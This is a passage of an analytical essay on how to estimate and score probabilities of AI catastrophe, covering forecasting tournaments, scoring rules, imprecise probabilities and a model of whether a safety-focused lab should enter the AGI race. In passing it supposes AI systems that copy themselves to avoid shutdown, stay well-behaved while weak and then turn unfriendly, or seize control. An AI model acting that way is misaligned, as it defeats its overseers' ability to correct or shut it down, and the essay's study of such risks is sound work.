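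Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies to the charge of one-sidedness. They argue that in policy, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They also argue that the estimates are probably too high, since people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, a high p(doom) can show commitment to a cause, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

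One can show that a method is biased in some direction without knowing the right answer, so these points are relevant. They justify lowering the estimates, but how far to lower them is again a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons people might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside. titotal names two: people expect the future to resemble the present, and they want to avoid distressing information. So, as far as belief is concerned, Englander is right that if the evidence can't support 10%, it can't support a confident 0.01% either.

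### 241 language models agree

Critics object to the estimates partly because they differ so widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports that language models largely agree. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Each model was asked for a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained that probability, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk put the question to every model five times at each level of reasoning effort it offered.

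| Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' answers listed loss of control as the most likely cause 88% of the time. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. For a typical model, the probability rises from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. The probabilities from newer models were closer together than those from older models, but no higher on average.

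If 241 people had investigated a question separately and nearly all had come back with about 10%, their agreement would be impressive. Whether it is impressive here depends on how far the models share their errors. With n sources and a correlation of r between the errors of any two, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. For 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it comes to fewer than ten.

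The correlation is probably high, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including the published estimates and quite possibly the survey question itself. Eighteen percent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Models that repeat published opinion would output about 10% whether the real danger was large or tiny, so in Bayes's rule their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

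Kauk leaves open whether more capable models give higher figures because they have some information about their own capabilities or just because they reproduce the literature on AI risk more faithfully. He suggests testing this by keeping published estimates of p(doom) out of the training data. If the models still gave 10%, repetition would not be enough to explain the figure. His study used a single wording in English. Since the "1 in X" form greatly changed college graduates' answers, it would also be worth testing whether the models still give 10% when the question takes a different form.

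People can produce the same kind of agreement. titotal imagines a well-known thinker who estimates the probability of a newly discovered danger at 5%. Others read the estimate and stay near it, so 5% comes to seem moderate. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that would have seemed moderate instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the medians from the 2022 tournament to influence later forecasts in the same way. If estimates of AI risk converge over the next few years, it will matter whether the forecasters had new evidence or had only read one another's estimates.

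### Ranges instead of single numbers

Goertzel expects a very broad spread, which suggests stating the spread as a compromise. When the evidence doesn't single out one number, an imprecise probability gives a range instead, such as 1% to 20%.

The philosopher James Joyce, who proved the result about incoherent beliefs being farther from the truth, defends such ranges with the example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Treating every possible bias as equally likely gives heads a probability of 50%, but it also gives a probability of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. A person who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for such an exact opinion. Joyce would represent this person's beliefs by a set of probability assignments, like a committee in which each member has precise beliefs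 and updates them by Bayes's rule. The person has a definite opinion only where all the members agree.

Another philosopher, Adam Elga, objected in 2010 that ranges of probabilities lead to bad decisions. Suppose somebody offers two bets, one right after the other, on whether the first AGI will be unfriendly.

| | If the first AGI is unfriendly | If it is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
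| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

A person with a single probability always wants at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. Someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% may refuse both, on a natural reading of imprecise probability, because A looks bad at 80% and B looks bad at 10%. That person would then turn down a certain $5. A narrower range doesn't avoid the problem, because the bookmaker can adjust the stakes to fit it.

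Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider both bets together, and every member of the committee favours taking the pair. Elga replies that bet B is the same bet whether or not somebody offered bet A a minute earlier. If it is reasonable to refuse B when it is offered alone, he sees no reason why having refused A should make it unreasonable. His argument shows that a person with a range needs a further rule for making decisions. It is less clear that it shows what to believe, since a person could pick a single number for betting without thinking that the evidence supports it. The same problem can arise in grantmaking. A foundation that rejects one grant because AI might be dangerous and another because it might be safe could be missing a pair that would be worthwhile in either case.

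Somebody also has to choose the ends of a range, and 1% to 20% is no easier to justify against 0.5% to 25% than 10% is against 12%. Evidence can also widen a range, even when everyone agrees on how strong it is. Suppose the probabilities held by a committee's members run from 1% to 50%, and all the members agree that some incident has a likelihood ratio of 5. The range becomes 4.8% to 83%, but the highest member's odds are still 99 times the lowest member's. That ratio stays the same as long as the members agree about the strength of each piece of evidence, so the range becomes narrow only when the evidence is strong enough to push every member close to 0% or every member close to 100%.

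A person who considers some numbers in the range more plausible than others can return to a single figure by averaging them, weighted by plausibility. But the average alone doesn't show how far apart the numbers were.

### Two people who both say 10%

Philosophers call a probability resilient if it is unlikely to change much with more evidence. Suppose Dara and Finn both give a 10% chance that the next system a project builds will fail a safety test. Dara's background knowledge is about as informative as having seen ten similar systems, one of which failed, while Finn's is about as informative as having seen a thousand, 100 of which failed.

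| | Dara | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next system fails | 10% | 10% |
| Probability for the one after, if the next fails | 18% | 10.1% |
| Probability that both fail | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Each of them should pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next system fails, so that price doesn't show how much they know. They would act differently after a failure, and they would pay different prices for a ticket that pays only if both systems fail. Dara also has more reason to pay for further tests, because the results could change her mind. Alexander makes the general point in Astral Codex Ten that a probability doesn't describe how much information a person has. People who object that a 10% estimate implies too much knowledge often assume that whoever gives it knows as much as Finn, when most people who give such a figure for AI risk know as little as Dara or less.

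Resilience isn't always a good sign. The sceptics in the 2023 project had very resilient estimates, and so do fanatics. An estimate may be resilient because a lot of evidence already supports it, or because the person holding it distrusts every kind of argument offered. To find out which, one has to ask what evidence the person has seen.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how analysts report uncertainty to governments. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state, with each probability, how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI risk forecasts rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people differ widely about them. Forecasters could easily report how much their estimates might change. One might say 10%, and add that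 a year of research would probably leave the figure between 3% and 30%. Christiano partly did this in September 2026, when he said that he had no model that gives stable estimates. This suggests that his 4% and 15% aren't resilient, though he didn't say how far he expects them to move.

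## The objection that the numbers cannot be proved wrong

A forecaster who relies on judgement can still earn trust if later events show that the judgement is good. Anyone can check a forecast of rain against the next day's weather, however the forecaster made it. Critics doubt that estimates of AI catastrophe can be tested this way. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this lack of validation in their new introduction to *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan nevertheless advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

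The objection contains three complaints. The first is that no single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance has allowed for both outcomes. The second is that the event may be decades away, so people have to act on the estimate long before they can check it. The third is that if the event is extinction, nobody will be left to check. The first complaint applies equally to a 10% chance of rain, and meteorologists dealt with it by scoring many forecasts together.

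### Scoring many forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If someone gives a 15% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about 15 should happen, though luck could easily produce anything from 8 to 22. Small probabilities take much longer to check. Someone who gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a chance of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of seeing none of them happen, even if every estimate is right. If the real chances are ten times smaller, seeing none is 90% likely. So if none of the events happens, that doesn't clearly show whether the estimates were right or ten times too high. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that nobody yet knows how to get people to forecast such low probabilities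 well.

Good calibration isn't enough either. If one AI model in ten fails a safety test, a forecaster who says 10% for every model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which models to worry about. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score in 1950 that also rewards telling cases apart. For each forecast it is

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A second forecaster can pick out a fifth of the models, half of which fail, and says 50% for those and 0% for the rest. If none of the rest fails, this forecaster averages 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

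The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. For someone who believes q and states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

and this is lowest when p equals q. The square is essential. If the score were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, a person who believed 15% would expect 0.15 + 0.7p, and would do best by saying 0%.

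Brier's rule works poorly for rare disasters because it barely distinguishes one very small probability from another. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.5% scores 0.990 and one who gave it one in a million scores 1.000. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It would give these two forecasters 5.3 and 13.8, and the difference is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes's rule.

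### Three quiet years

Consider two forecasters of an AI catastrophe within three years. One says 15%, as Christiano does for a loss of control, and the other says 0.5%. If three years pass without a catastrophe, the worried forecaster gave that outcome 85% and the calm one gave it 99.5%. The likelihood ratio is

0.995 / 0.85 ≈ 1.17.

An observer who began by giving each forecaster an even chance of being right should now favour the calm one by about 54 to 46. The forecasters' Brier scores, 0.0225 and 0.000025, differ by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one is 900 times the other. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the worried forecaster by 0.15 / 0.005, or 30 to 1, but there might be no survivors to do the calculation.

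If the risk stays constant and both forecasters repeat their estimates every three years, each quiet period multiplies the odds in favor of the lower estimate by another 1.17. Those odds take 19 periods, or 57 years, to reach 20 to 1. If the worried forecaster is right, the chance of 57 quiet years is under 5%, so strong evidence against the higher estimate builds up only in a future that the estimate makes unlikely. But moving the deadline doesn't protect the worried forecaster from being checked. If others keep a record, someone who says 15% every three years loses a little credibility after each quiet period.

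If the catastrophe is extinction, the record is also one-sided. Only survivors can keep score, so the forecaster with the lower estimate will have the better score in every record anyone reads. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk in such cases. Some say it isn't, because nobody could have observed anything else, but a person who has walked across a field unharmed has some reason to think it contained few mines, even if they couldn't have noticed the alternative. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because it only affects whether three quiet years have a likelihood ratio of 1.17 or 1.

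The waiting time is long because there is only one question. If the two forecasters differed just as much on nineteen unrelated questions, one year could provide as much evidence as 57 years of waiting on this question. Researchers have therefore looked for other questions, or other ways of scoring, to substitute for the one they can't settle.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried several substitutes at once in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 forecasters were superforecasters, and the others were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, some of which would resolve within two years and others not until 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts'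 knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

The work had four stages. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and written reasons. The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants could gain by persuading an opponent only if that improved the opponent's forecast. These are the median forecasts for AI at the end.

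| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters said 1% and the experts 6%. Without that condition, the same respondents' medians were 0.225% and 2%.

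The two groups barely converged. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One said his teammates, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time he had forgotten the question. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the institute's 2023 project, which included video calls, also produced little convergence, so Karger concluded that poor engagement wasn't the reason.

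Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that when people face little risk of an embarrassing result, they may look for evidence that confirms what they already think. This explanation supports the critics. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which fits this explanation but also fits a simpler one. Someone who thinks the danger will come with AGI in the 2040s should have ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not they are looking for confirmation.

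Waiting won't settle the matter. If AI hasn't killed a tenth of humanity by 2030, the result will favour the superforecasters' median over the experts' by only 1.003 to 1. If it hasn't done so by 2100, the ratio will be about 1.11. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, the ratio for the extinction forecasts will be about 1.03. Two small probabilities can differ eightfold and still make it almost equally likely that the event won't happen.

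### Predicting other people's answers

For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The score depended on how close these predictions were to the groups' answers, so the institute could calculate it as soon as the forecasts were in. The method assumes that careful people who pool their reasoning tend to get near the truth, and that anyone trying to predict their answer therefore has to think about the truth too.

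The score's obvious weakness is that it rewards knowing what the group thinks. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put a risk at 20% but expects the group to say 1%. Their own estimate doesn't affect their score, so to score well they should predict that the group will say 1%. If they are right, their score will be excellent, but it won't show whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%.

The tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for all experts. Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. If it does,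 the lower estimates deserve more weight.

Superforecasters had higher scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored higher because they know each other's habits. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This lowered their scores, but someone who misjudges what others think of a danger can still be right about the danger itself.

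### Short-run questions

The answer to a question that will be settled soon may be evidence about the long-run risk, or it may show whose judgement deserves trust.

The answer to a forecasting question can favour one side only if the two sides expected different answers. A reader of the institute's announcement quotes a finding that the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, on the METR question from the 2023 project, the sceptics saw only about a 1% chance that anyone would find a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If someone did, they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. These figures imply that the sceptics should drop only from 0.1% to 0.09% if nobody finds such a model, which they think is almost certain.

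Judging people by their record assumes that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives a reason to doubt this. People who forecast a few months ahead learn that things usually change more slowly than they expect. Expecting slow change helps them over months but could mislead them over decades, when small changes have time to accumulate.

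The tournament has since provided a first test. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled, covering AI, energy, carbon capture and weapons. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

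| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these results favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, would be a mistake because the same general advance in language models lay behind all four results. If the groups disagreed only about how fast AI would improve, the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting experts similarly regard the underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 as one big correlated failure. Others think the usual method,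 which starts from historical rates and adjusts them slightly, works unusually badly for AI.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that trends would continue. The group median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended trends.

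The institute then checked whether the most accurate people held different views about existential risk. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-run risks, so neither side can claim that people with a better record agree with it. This isn't strong evidence that skill makes no difference, however. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for part of anyone's score, which would hide a weak relationship. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who expect little change do well on such questions, and would continue to do well until shortly before a catastrophe.

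The next batch of questions settles in 2030. It will give the institute a longer record to compare with the same people's long-run estimates.

### Smaller harms

People can also count disasters much smaller than extinction. Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the 2022 tournament, is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). In this project, which Tim Harford described in the Financial Times in September 2026, AI systems forecast the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are observable, and Harford thinks we may learn something from them about the larger ones. AIRO's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

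The weak point is the step from small disasters to large ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Insider.gr reported the same panel's medians for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 as 2% for the experts and 0.88% for the superforecasters. An AI accident that kills 50 people will therefore slightly favour the superforecasters, although they consider the larger catastrophe less likely than the experts do.

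The two groups differ mainly over how often a small disaster would be accompanied by a very large one. Dividing each group's median for the large disaster by its median for the small one gives roughly 3.2% (2 / 62) for the experts and 1.3% (0.88 / 70) for the superforecasters. One accident can't test either figure. A long series of accidents of different sizes could show how quickly accidents become rarer as they get bigger, but the trend would have to be extended from 50 people to a tenth of humanity, a factor of about 16 million. As with titotal's terrorist attacks, a slight bend in the curve would change the answer enormously. The causes may also differ. The panel most often expected smaller disasters to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the frequency of such errors may have little to do with whether a much more capable system would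 try to take control.

AIRO's use of AI forecasters helps with the shortage of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes such a forecaster as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. One of them took five minutes to read websites, split the work among several copies of itself and estimate a 7% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. A system this fast can build a record on thousands of questions while a human team works on a few.

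But the record covers near-term events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* found that only a fraction of the questions in a leading test of AI forecasters had settled, most of them with very short horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison. Astral Codex Ten considers AI forecasters as good as the best humans on ordinary questions, but says both keep underestimating AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. The article counts this among their failures. Telling the systems to assume fast AI progress doesn't correct this. According to the institute's researchers, the systems then raise every AI-related estimate without working out what follows from the assumption.

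Researchers could test long-range forecasting skill by building a model without information about recent events and having it forecast them. They could then score its fifty-year forecasts immediately. A good score would show that the model could have predicted the past fifty years, which contained no AI catastrophe and no AGI.

### Appointing a judge

Some questions, such as whether humanity has lost control over its future, will never have a clear answer even if everyone is alive to look for one. The question's writers can name a judge or a panel in advance and agree to accept the verdict. The 2022 tournament included a question of this kind, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

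A verdict makes scoring possible, but people are then forecasting the verdict rather than AGI itself. Someone may be sure that AGI will exist by 2030 and still give this question a low probability, because Bostrom may use a stricter definition or decline to comment. A panel depends less on one person's habits, though whoever picks its members can influence the result.

Panels could also judge probabilities. In 2036, a group with access to company records might estimate how likely a catastrophe had been over the previous ten years, much as historians ask how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war. Records of near misses could make its estimate better than any made in 2026. But no panel could do this after human extinction, and its estimate would still be a subjective probability. If the panel shared the forecasters' mistaken views, it would give them good scores despite their errors.

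### Warnings that change the outcome

Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France. The king planned to have him executed, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to keep him alive.

Warnings about AI may also affect whether they come true, and the people who issue them usually hope they won't. In October 2026, the Harvard Gazette interviewed Stephen Casper, a co-author of a "pre-mortem" from Harvard's Belfer Center, for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The paper imagines a terrorist attack that uses AI and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper said he and his colleagues hoped to help prevent such an attack, or at least a second one. If governments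 and companies follow the advice and no attack happens, anyone who judges the warning by the outcome will think it was exaggerated.

A forecaster might try to allow for the effect of the warning. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act, and the chance that they act is four times the probability the forecaster publishes. Publishing 20% would make action 80% likely and reduce the real chance of a catastrophe to 8%. Publishing 12.5% would make action 50% likely, and the real chance would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, so the forecast would still be correct after everyone had read it.

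With some other reactions, no such number exists. If governments act only when the published figure is 10% or more, then publishing 10% or more makes the real chance 5%, and publishing anything lower leaves it at 20%, so any single figure the forecaster publishes will be wrong. The two conditional estimates, 20% without action and 5% with it, are correct in either case.

Forecasters should therefore say what response they are assuming, as a study by 272 experts does. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation.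 When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, all 24 estimates fell, but five stayed above 10%. Most people alive today should be able to see how these estimates turn out, though they may disagree about what counts as damage to democracy on that scale.

Stating the assumption behind an estimate makes it clearer, but can also make it harder to prove wrong. If governments take precautions and nothing happens, the outcome tests only the estimate that assumed precautions. The higher estimate, which assumed none, remains untested. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. If no disaster follows, worried people can credit the pause and sceptics can say there was never any danger. The absence of a disaster won't show who is right, but more specific evidence might, such as logs of an attack that a new safeguard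 stopped. It would also help if forecasters wrote down beforehand which precautions they would count as a serious response, so that they couldn't later use a minor rule to explain away a failed prediction.

### Settling who won the race

Estimates of which project will build AGI first look easier to check. The event may still be decades away (Metaculus keeps its first-developer question open until 2075), but people may well be around to see which project wins. Either result would also help compare forecasters. If one forecaster gives project A 35% and another gives it 20%, a win for A favours the first by 1.75 to 1, and a loss favours the second by about 1.23 to 1. Both ratios are larger than the 1.17 from three quiet years, although the race happens only once. In the meantime, forecasters can build a record by predicting which project will lead at the end of each year.

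This answer to the objection is incomplete, because some winners might leave nobody to settle the question. Suppose projects A and B each have a 50% chance of being first, and A's system never kills everyone but B's has a 10% chance of doing so before anyone can announce a result. The question is then settled in 95% of cases, and A wins 50/95 of those, or about 53%. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should say 53%, despite believing 50%. If B's system had a 40% chance of killing everyone, the figure would be 62.5%. Scoring therefore rewards forecasters for overstating the chances of safer projects, and it leaves out the cases in which an unfriendly AI came first and did the most harm.

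People would also learn little about how safe a system is from knowing which project built it. If they survived, they could watch what the first AGI did, but an unfriendly system might behave well for years while it was too weak to do otherwise. Their observations would test only a forecaster's estimate for the winning project, because each of the other estimates assumed that a different project had won. If one forecaster had given the winner's system a 5% chance of being unfriendly and another had given it 15%, a friendly outcome would favour the first by only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1.

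## What a rough probability can decide

People who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic finished at 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant at 20%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the catastrophe would do harm worth $1,000 trillion, and that a programme of safety tests costs $100 million and removes a hundredth of the risk. The programme is worth its cost if the probability is above

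cost / (share of the risk removed × harm) = $100 million / (0.01 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.001%.

Both participants' probabilities are far above that, so both should pay for the tests. A worldwide halt to AI development that costs $20 trillion and removes half the risk breaks even at a probability of 4%. The concerned participant should support the halt and the sceptic should oppose it, so their disagreement about the probability matters here.

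It therefore helps to work out which probabilities would change a decision before arguing about which one is right. If every plausible value is on the same side of the break-even point, more research on the probability can't improve the decision. Other inputs may still be in doubt, such as how often the tests catch a problem. If they never do, no probability of catastrophe justifies running them.

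### Whether a cautious project should join the race

Suppose a cautious group is deciding whether to build advanced AI itself, and somebody will build AGI whatever it does. Let

- w be the group's chance of winning if it joins;
- q_s be the risk that its system is unfriendly if it wins;
- q_o be the risk from the other projects if it stays out;
- q_o' be the risk from the others, if one of them wins, once its entry has put them under more pressure.

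If the group stays out, the total risk is q_o. If it joins, the total is

w × q_s + (1 − w) × q_o' = q_o' − w(q_o' − q_s).

Joining lowers the total only if this is less than q_o, which means

w(q_o' − q_s) > q_o' − q_o.

The left side is the benefit of sometimes replacing a more dangerous winner, and the right side is the harm from the added pressure. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra rivals usually lead to fewer precautions, which is some reason to expect harm.

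Suppose a group has a 25% chance of building AI first and a 10% risk of making it unfriendly if it does, while its rivals' risk is 20% if the group stays out. If its entry raises their risk to 22%, the total risk falls from 20% to 19%, because the 3-point benefit of possibly winning in their place exceeds the 2-point harm of making them riskier. If their risk rises to 24%, the benefit is 3.5 points and the harm is 4, so the total rises to 20.5%. The break-even point is about 23.3%. Nobody can estimate a rival's risk well enough to tell 22% from 24%, so rough probabilities can't settle whether the group should enter.

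But the overall level of risk hardly matters here. If all the risks were ten times smaller, so that the group's was 1% and the rivals' rose from 2% to 2.2%, joining would still lower the total by a twentieth. So two people with p(doom)s of 2% and 20% can agree on whether the group should join, if they agree on how much safer it is than its rivals and by what proportion its joining would raise the rivals' risk. The limits for a group half as dangerous as its rivals are as follows.

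| Group's chance of winning | Largest proportional rise in the rivals' risk that joining can offset |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 50% |

A small group has little room for error, although it may also put little pressure on anyone.

The group itself may become less cautious as it competes. If the rivals' risk rises to 22%, joining no longer lowers the total risk once the group's own risk reaches 14%. But the group might also make its rivals safer, for example by publishing methods they can copy or by teaching customers to expect certain precautions. If the rivals' risk fell to 19%, joining would lower the total risk even if the group's own system had a higher risk of 22%.

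Joining can also bring AGI forward. Suppose the chance that anybody builds AGI by some deadline is 60% without the group and 64% with it. Even in the favourable case, where the group lowers the chance that AGI is unfriendly once it exists from 20% to 19%, the risk of an unfriendly AGI by the deadline rises slightly, from 12% to about 12.2%. How much this matters depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

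### The companies' reasons for taking part

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend their work with a version of this argument. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives the founders' reasons. They thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps within a decade, and they weren't confident that it would go well. They conceded that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong. A later Anthropic text, quoted by kouteiheika in a Hacker News comment, calls the company's decision to go ahead a "calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

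Anthropic claims that AGI will arrive with or without it, and that q_s is lower than q_o. The quoted passage contains no estimate of how much the company's presence raises the risk from everyone else, and the result in the example above depended on that number.

Altman made a similar case for OpenAI in his 2015 email to Musk about Google. OpenAI's 2018 charter added that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But in June 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave no company more than a 33.1% chance of building the first AGI. If several companies are close together,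 none of them may reach 50% until very late, so the promise might have no effect in the kind of race it was meant to prevent.

Critics dispute each part of the argument. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, the company's early researchers significantly sped up AI development, gave flawed safety reasons for doing so, and did not set an example for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. If this is right, q_o' is above q_o, but it is hard to tell by how much because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same years without Anthropic.

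Other critics think q_s is higher than the company believes. Amodei has said that the fear of an AI that ruthlessly pursues one narrow goal rests on a hidden assumption. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical discussion of his January 2026 essay, replies that this supposed assumption is a carefully argued conclusion. If ruthlessness is the default, one company's good intentions may not make its system much safer. If the risk were 78% for the careful group and 80% for the others, a rise of just 0.7 points in the others' risk would cancel the benefit of joining. kouteiheika worries instead that the rich and powerful will monopolise the technology. An AI used that way counts as unfriendly, so this is also an objection to the company's estimate of q_s.

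In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly. This supports the claim that AI development will continue whether or not governments keep up. But Anthropic's models are part of that progress, so some of it would not have happened without Anthropic.

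The company also has a large financial interest in the answer. Quartz thought Amodei's January essay read partly as a positioning statement by the head of a leading AI company. Even without such an interest, the people who start a project are likely to be the ones who overestimate how safe it will be. Suppose ten groups each have a true risk of 20% if they win, and each group's estimate of its own risk has a random error with a standard deviation of five points. On average, the most optimistic group will put its risk at about 12%. If that group has a 25% chance of winning, and its entry raises its rivals' risk from 20% to 22%, it will expect to lower the total risk to 19.6% but will actually raise it to 21.5%.

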